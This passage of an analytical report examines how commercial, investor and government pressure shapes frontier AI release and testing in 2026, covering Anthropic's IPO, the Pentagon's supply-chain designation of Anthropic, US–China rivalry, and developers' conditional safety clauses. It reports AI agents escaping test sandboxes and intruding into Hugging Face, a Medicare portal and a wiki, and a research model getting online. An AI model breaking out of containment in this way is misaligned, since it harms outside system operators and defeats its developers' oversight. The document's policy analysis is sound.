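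Frequent changes in which company leads are a bad sign if, as in some race models, a narrow lead makes companies careless. They are a better sign if no single release decides the competition. Which of these applies depends on whether customers who leave come back, and the number of lead changes doesn't measure that.

Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models. Its prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company also calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. That share doesn't measure how well Anthropic tests its models,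 because careful work such as reading transcripts uses hardly any computing power.

Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. Revenue still rose by almost half that quarter.

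Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that this has happened. Investors can learn more from the account of how releases produce revenue, since it describes how the business works now.

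### What investors add to the pressure

Frontier developers commit to paying for computing power years before they know how much of it they will sell. As of its amended November 2026 filing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. If sales stopped growing, the next year's commitments would use up all of its revenue.

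Most of that revenue comes from usage, which customers can reduce, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). A company in this position has good reason to worry about any delay that might send customers to competitors.

Anthropic could survive a delay. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. If three more months of testing cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or little more than 1% of that cash. A delay would become dangerous only if it slowed growth for years. An executive who says the company can't afford three months is therefore making a prediction about customers, which the company's cash balance alone doesn't support.

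Companies have also competed to reach investors first. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts had argued that listing first could be decisive because investors might not want to back two giant AI companies at once. In October, OpenAI hurried to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, two people told Reuters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. One of them said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had sped up since it launched Astra.

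Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters, describes companies competing at the same time to build the most capable model, get enough computing power to train the next one, and do well on the stock market. These efforts reinforce each other, because a new capability helps justify the next round of funding, which pays for the computing power. On this account, hurrying a launch can be worthwhile if investors are watching, even if few customers want the product immediately.

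Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17. The listing and a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That was the largest such sale on record.

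It is too early to tell how the listing will affect Anthropic's releases. The new shareholders can't outvote the seven founders, who together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The share price could still influence managers, because many employees now own shares they will eventually be able to sell, and a low price makes raising more money expensive. If public investors cause Anthropic to shorten testing, the change should show up in the first few releases after November 2026.

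AI shares fell in September after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the fall as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for leaders who sincerely want to. Investors may have been worried about lower sales or alarmed to hear that the technology was so dangerous. Only investors worried about sales would reward a company for cutting its tests. Altman also said that same week that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, so companies don't always give in to pressure from investors.

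### What a panel of experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers, a process known as the Delphi method. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

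Saeri and colleagues describe these estimates as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower threshold. The category also covers races between states, so the 16.6% isn't an estimate for companies alone. The category's definition already assumed that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the panel's estimates can't show whether it does.

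The experts considered competitive dynamics one of the most severe risks, but they thought that what the study calls pragmatic mitigations could reduce its chance of causing catastrophe to below 10%. They put five other risks above 10% even with those mitigations in place. People who see competition as inescapable would have expected it to be among the five.

### Explanations that don't need a race

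Launches may cluster because the technology becomes ready for everyone at about the same time. Developers buy similar chips, read the same research and hire each other's staff. Once models could interpret a screenshot well enough to click the right button, several companies could build a browser agent within months, and each would have wanted to even without competitors. This explains most of the launch table quite well, but not why Google overruled its reviewers or why Altman brought releases forward.

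Companies may also be careless for reasons other than competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure and corporate indifference as separate factors that make AI more dangerous. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blames the intrusion on a "greedy company" and a government that did nothing to stop it. A monopolist would also want revenue sooner, so greed doesn't depend on competition.

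A third argument is that customers punish unsafe products, so competition should make companies more careful. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems. The fall in Alphabet's share price after Bard's mistake shows how quickly a bad demonstration can cost a company money. Contracts that are easy to end also help, because they let customers switch to a safer model as well as a better one.

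However, customers did not clearly punish OpenAI in 2026. Its growth reportedly sped up after it launched Astra in September, within two months of announcing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That account comes from a company that was looking for investors, and growth might have been even faster without the incident. But the result is unsurprising, since the intrusion did not affect customers' data.

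A careful company may not get the full benefit of its care. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry and bring new regulation, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. If all developers share the damage from one company's accident, each has less reason to spend money on preventing its own accidents.

Researchers could separate these explanations with records that companies already keep.

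| Evidence | If competition shortens testing | If technology ripens for all at once | If customers punish unsafe products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release dates before and after a rival's surprise launch | Dates move forward | Dates stay the same | Dates move only if the product is safe enough |
| Hours of testing for each new ability | Fall when a rival is close | Don't depend on rivals | Rise after incidents at any company |
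| Customers who leave after a safety incident | Few | No prediction | Many, mostly to safer rivals |

The first row would be the most useful, because a surprise launch is close to an experiment. A researcher could compare a developer's calendar on 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1, with its calendar two weeks later. If planned releases moved forward and the tests before them got shorter, the technology can't have been the reason, since it hadn't changed in those two weeks. If the releases moved forward but the tests stayed as long, the company had spare time in its schedule and used it without giving up any safety.

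The calendar would also need to include the reason a date moved. Other developers learned about cheaper training methods from DeepSeek's launch, which also threatened their sales, and a company might release sooner because of what it learned rather than because it feared losing customers. Messages between managers and testers, like those Frenkel and colleagues describe, could settle the question if they mentioned a competitor. Courts or regulators could ask for such messages, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on employees willing to share them.

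## How do governments add to the pressure?

Governments have their own reasons to want AI deployed quickly. Competing with other governments and buying AI systems mostly lead a government to push for speed. It also has reasons to slow companies down when it regulates them or has to clean up after AI agents enter its computers. Officials in one country can push in both directions in the same year. In 2026, the US military wanted new models within a month of their release, while California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

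### Washington's case for speed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan directs federal agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back and to give frontier models to staff whose work could benefit. It also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of their national security risks, but it doesn't require developers to wait for the test results before releasing a model.

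In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden warned that AI could create new threats unless safeguards were in place, and said that America, not China, must lead its development.

The two aims came into open conflict in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, Trump downplays* (2026) reports that he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump's allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was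 too divided to act.

On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said "we're leading by a lot" (The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026)). The United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but he said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead. He also said that the Department of Justice and the FBI already regulate AI companies, and that the companies should otherwise regulate themselves (Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*). He signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies that day.

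Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead doesn't obviously support going as fast as possible, because a country with a large lead has time to spare. But he also expects a winner, a loser and probably no "second place", which is a reason to hurry. In the two-country model by Roussel and colleagues, that belief corresponds to a winner's advantage of 1, the value that makes pausing hardest. The case for speed would be much weaker if the runner-up did fairly well.

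### What Beijing has asked for

China's best-known AI targets concern how widely AI is used. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan aims for a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, but it doesn't define the rate. If 70% of firms had tried an agent once, one official could report success, while another who counted the share of work done by agents might report 5%. Vague targets can still create pressure, because a local government that wants to look successful has a reason to install agents whether or not anyone needs them.

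Since August 2023, China has also required companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with regulators before offering the public a chatbot able to influence public opinion. These rules mainly control content and do much less to stop an agent from breaking into a foreign website. China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. *Китай отговори*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, describes Chinese leaders as keeping domestic security and international competition entirely separate. In its account, they enforce strict rules at home while supporting faster development for industry, and they aren't willing to accept limits from abroad.

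Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

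*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei combined his call for a slower pace with demands for action against China. He wanted Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad. A government would probably reject that package even if it liked the idea of slowing down, so Beijing's answer is weak evidence of how it would treat an offer that bound both countries equally.

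Chinese experts gave fuller reasons at a forum in Hong Kong in December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception overlaps with Amodei's greatest worry, AI systems that build their own successors. Gong Ke, who runs an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He noted that civil aviation combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Neither man speaks for the government.

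### Are the two countries in the same race?

Some evidence suggests that both the United States and China want a decisive lead in AI. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In its 2017 AI plan, China set the goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba named superintelligence as the ultimate goal of its AI work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

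Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose earlier work with Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric, disputes the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A longer version of the argument, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, holds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many of those who warn about China stand to gain investment or looser regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and doubts that anyone was yet racing to AGI when it was published.

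The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence could be true even though the people making it have an interest in it. A secretive government could pursue superintelligence without announcing it. But most of the evidence about China also fits ordinary industrial policy. A state bank may invest in AI because it expects factories to use it, and officials may keep engineers in the country to protect trade secrets. Alibaba's ambitions are its own rather than the government's. The evidence for a state race would be stronger if the government took scarce chips away from companies serving customers and concentrated them in one laboratory. The AI Plus targets suggest the opposite, since running agents for most of the country would use many chips.

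The dispute over China's aims matters less for internet access than for superintelligence. A laboratory can pursue superintelligence while keeping its models offline for much of their training, but agents need a connection to place orders or file forms for most of a country's firms. If China cares mainly about adoption, it has at least as much reason to connect agents as it would if it wanted to build superintelligence first. American officials who see those agents spreading may then conclude that they have to speed up too, even if China is mainly trying to raise productivity.

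*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads. As in the stag hunt, each country's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Guo's complaint about "vicious competition" doesn't show that China has felt compelled to race, but a Chinese planner who reads the opening page of the American plan has reason to think the United States wants to win.

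### Britain competes by adoption

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, so they compete to use models built elsewhere. In January 2025, the British government backed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for it. The plan advised public bodies to look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly and expand the ones that work. A year later, the government chose Anthropic to help build an agent for its main website, GOV.UK, starting with help for job seekers.

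Britain has also developed unusual expertise in AI's risks. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but needs developers' cooperation to get early access. In 2024, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A country that needs American models and investment has little bargaining power over the companies that supply them, and it may fear losing access if it regulates alone.

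That fear has some basis. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland at first. OpenAI didn't attribute the delay to a particular rule, but a minister who measures success by adoption would see it as a loss. The delay could also benefit people in the excluded countries by letting others discover the agent's early faults, as when a company waits for a rival to release first.

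### The military as a customer

A government that wants to win the AI race may also be the customer in the greatest hurry. In a memo of 9 January, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He said the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model pursues the goals people intended. The memo does not estimate either risk.

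Hegseth ordered seven projects with tight deadlines. One develops agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target. Another develops agents for office work, and a third gives AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Project leaders must report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months.

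He also told the department's AI office to work with suppliers so that the latest models reach users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying future models. But one of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. If a developer's own tests missed a capability like that, military testers who started on the day of release would find it about a month after soldiers had begun using the model.

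Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks". It is unclear from his wording whether he meant the tests themselves or the things that slow them down. A faster testing laboratory would reduce delays without reducing safety, but a waiver could mean that nobody runs the test.

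Governments can have good reasons to deploy AI quickly. Armies often use imperfect equipment because soldiers may die while they wait for something better, and field use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. But when one radio fails, the others usually keep working. If three million people use the same AI model, a fault in it can appear everywhere at once, and an opponent who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

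The memo probably adds more pressure to deploy AI systems quickly than to give them internet access. Classified military networks are largely separate from the public internet, so an agent that plans a military campaign may have less contact with outside systems than one that books a flight. The 30 days start only when the developer releases the model, and the developer chooses when to do that. Competition pushes developers to release sooner, because if a company spends three more months on testing, the department will use another company's model in the meantime.

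### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

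When the talks failed, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. By then, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the first designation violated the law it relied on and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The Pentagon could stop using Claude if it disliked the terms, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon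 can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority didn't require hostile intent because the law in this case defines a supply-chain risk as coming from "any person", whereas the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required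 malicious intent.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the Washington majority found, on the same facts, that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The second designation remains in force, so contractors may still have to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced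 a decision by 20 November, when Morse was writing.

Losing the contract hardly threatened Anthropic, since the full $200 million is about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The larger threat was that contractors might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to exclude it only from their military work. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

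The Pentagon may not simply reward companies with fewer limits. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had refused from Anthropic. The difference may be in the exact wording, or in who decides whether an operation breaks the rules. OpenAI's statement of principles describes its role as helping to inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone". Personal hostility or Anthropic's public criticism could also explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently, as Lin's ruling suggests.

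The dispute was about what a customer may do with a finished model. Anthropic wasn't asking for more time to test Claude or for limits on its internet access, so the case is only indirect evidence about those precautions. But it does show that a company that refuses a powerful customer can lose business with other customers.

Government pressure also gives a cautious company a reason to stay at the frontier, because a supplier that the government can easily replace would have less chance of keeping its limits. Former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic in September, despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and that the administration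 was not fully united on the company.

### "China will not stop" as an argument against rules

National rivalry affects even American companies that don't sell to the military. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

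The argument that regulation would slow a country in the AI race can be used against many kinds of rules. *Against racing to AGI* points out that companies such as OpenAI have used it against rules on copyrighted training material, which have little to do with preventing AI agents from escaping a sandbox. Because the argument works equally well against copyright rules and safety rules, it doesn't help legislators tell a costly precaution from an inexpensive one.

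To judge a rule, a legislator would need to know how much it would delay developers and whether that delay would change which country is ahead. Requiring developers to report intrusions within a few days would barely slow them, while requiring them to keep every agent offline would remove whole products. Chinese companies also have to complete government assessments before launching a public chatbot, so a rule for American companies doesn't necessarily put them at a disadvantage.

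Federal regulation still depends heavily on companies' consent. For example, a presidential order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing by the National Security Agency. State governments have been tougher. In August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop a whole category of test, and California has since gone to court. The federal government can therefore urge a developer to move faster while a state objects that the developer has already moved too fast.

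Governments have another reason to be strict when AI agents enter their own systems. The chemistry teacher could do little about the agents on his wiki, but after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia could question the company's executives in parliament and consider criminal charges. In the formula for sandbox checks, this power to respond raises *r*, the share of outsiders' losses that the developer eventually bears. The increase may not help anyone else, because a developer could keep its agents away from government sites and take no more care with wikis.

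### How long is the American lead?

If American developers took more care, they might lose some or all of their lead over China. Estimates of that lead differ because they measure different things. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that American models were usually no more than six to 12 months ahead. This is one executive's judgement, and he has an interest in the policies it supports.

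Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That figure may be out of date, and it is based on an index that combines many tests, so it doesn't measure how many agents a country can run.

The gap between American and Chinese models can be smaller on a single exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 narrowly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, though it still trailed without them. If the 0813 in its name is its date, the Chinese model overtook Opus 4.8's score within 11 weeks.

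Suppose the United States leads China by six to 12 months. If every American developer made a one-time delay of three months for extra testing, the country would still be three to nine months ahead. A permanently slower pace would eventually eliminate the lead. The table shows how long that would take if both countries had been advancing equally fast and China kept its pace.

| New American pace | Six-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
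|---|---|---|
| 90% of the old pace | 60 months | 120 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months |

China's pace might well change if American developers slowed down. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese progress depends partly on American releases, slower releases would slow both countries. If half the American slowdown carried over to China, every figure in the table would double.

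A leading American company's lead over its domestic rivals is much shorter than the country's lead over China. Amodei also estimated that the top American developers were only a few months apart, and Epoch's median lead between companies was about seven weeks. A company that delayed alone for three months would probably fall behind American rivals long before a Chinese one caught up. It might cite China to explain its hurry, but its domestic competitors limit how long it can wait more than China does. A federal rule that applied to all American developers would remove most of that domestic pressure, so the government could use part of the national lead for caution where a single company can't.

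People who expect AI to speed up its own development argue that each month could be far more valuable than the table suggests. If the leading models can soon do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody can close. They may be right, but a mistake would also be most dangerous during those months, so the same expectation makes testing more valuable.

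### Export controls and the time they buy

Governments can also give developers more time for caution by lengthening their lead over foreign rivals. Developers need advanced chips to train models and to run agents for customers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions so that American developers can slow down without being overtaken. If the controls extended a six-month lead to nine months, developers could spend the extra three months on testing and still be six months ahead.

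The US government has not applied its chip export controls consistently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* refers to repeated loosening, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Such sales earn money for an American company and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but they also shorten the delay the controls were meant to impose on those developers.

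American restrictions on China's access to computing power also make cooperation harder. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from controlling technology it depends on. She said the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would look like while the restrictions are in place. The restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so the delay they cause may be temporary.

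Export controls also don't require American developers to use their lead over China for safety. A company that is nine months ahead of China but seven weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor still has the same reason to release on schedule.

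## Can one company slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone can expect American rivals to catch up within weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each allowed for this at some point by making their own precautions depend partly on what competitors do. These conditions appeared in their safety frameworks, which set out what protection a dangerous model needs.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer's are weaker. Besides announcing the change and checking the overall risk, OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what the other developer did. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's and share information to show that they are.

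Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar exception. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Outside this exception, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

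Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Even a careful rival can now keep Anthropic from pausing if it is close enough, whereas the old exception depended on how careless the rival was.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is the vaguest. Under it, the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but there is no test for deciding whether they have.

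OpenAI's clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention what will happen to the clause on rivals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

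### How a conditional promise can help or harm

The reasoning behind these clauses is strongest for misuse. Suppose a criminal wants help breaking into a hospital's computers. If one company's model refuses and another's agrees, the criminal uses the second. The first company's safeguards then do little to protect the hospital, but they still slow the company's releases and annoy its customers.

The same reasoning fails for agents that break out of a test. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face regardless of Anthropic's safeguards, and a second developer whose sandbox failed to contain its agents would cause additional intrusions. A company that relaxed its containment because a rival had done so would therefore make outsiders worse off. None of the three clauses clearly distinguishes between the two kinds of risk, although OpenAI's requirement to check the overall risk could prevent it from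 relaxing containment if the company applied it strictly.

A conditional promise can also discourage rivals from cutting their testing. A developer that knows others will match such a cut can expect only a temporary advantage from it. This strategy, called Conditionally Safe in the race experiments, gives a careful company some protection that an unconditional promise doesn't.

But the same matching can lead every company to test less. Suppose two companies test each model for 12 weeks and a third tests for four. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could each cut their testing to five weeks and still be more protective than the third. The third would then stand out less, so it would have less to lose by cutting its own testing to three weeks, and the others could follow again. A company might honestly judge that each cut adds little to the overall risk, since the least protective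 developer was already creating most of it.

Both effects depend on companies being able to see what their rivals do. OpenAI admits in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, it could hardly "rigorously confirm" a rival's safeguards, so the clause might never come into force. But a manager who only suspects that rivals are testing less can still shorten a test schedule without invoking any clause.

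Anthropic's newer condition has a different weakness. Even if every developer adopted it, only a company with a long lead would have to stop. Long leads will be rare, since the median lead between companies has been about seven weeks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company with a long lead also already has the most reason to be careful.

### What the companies did

Companies have sometimes held back when no rule required it. The table compares five cases.

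| Case | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Worry about speeding up the field | About a year | Safety research with the model | Nobody outside, at the time |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | The Hugging Face intrusion, and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, evaluations and customer products | Mainly OpenAI |
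| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | A research model that got online | 11 days | Products, and security tests using agents | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | From late September, still held back in mid-November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, announced 30 November 2026 | A higher internal standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Work on existing models and safety | Possibly evaluators inside the company |

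Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company didn't want to show off abilities that might make others rush. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and started the rush anyway. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

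By holding Claude back, Anthropic may have delayed the rush by some months, because an earlier chatbot could have alarmed Google just as ChatGPT did. But Anthropic couldn't prevent the rush while another company had a similar product and was willing to release it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

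OpenAI didn't set an end date for the remaining work. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Many workloads that used Astra were still waiting when OpenAI made the announcement, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

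Under a new rule, OpenAI's software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. During the ExploitGym tests in June, the staff on call had let the work continue after a warning.

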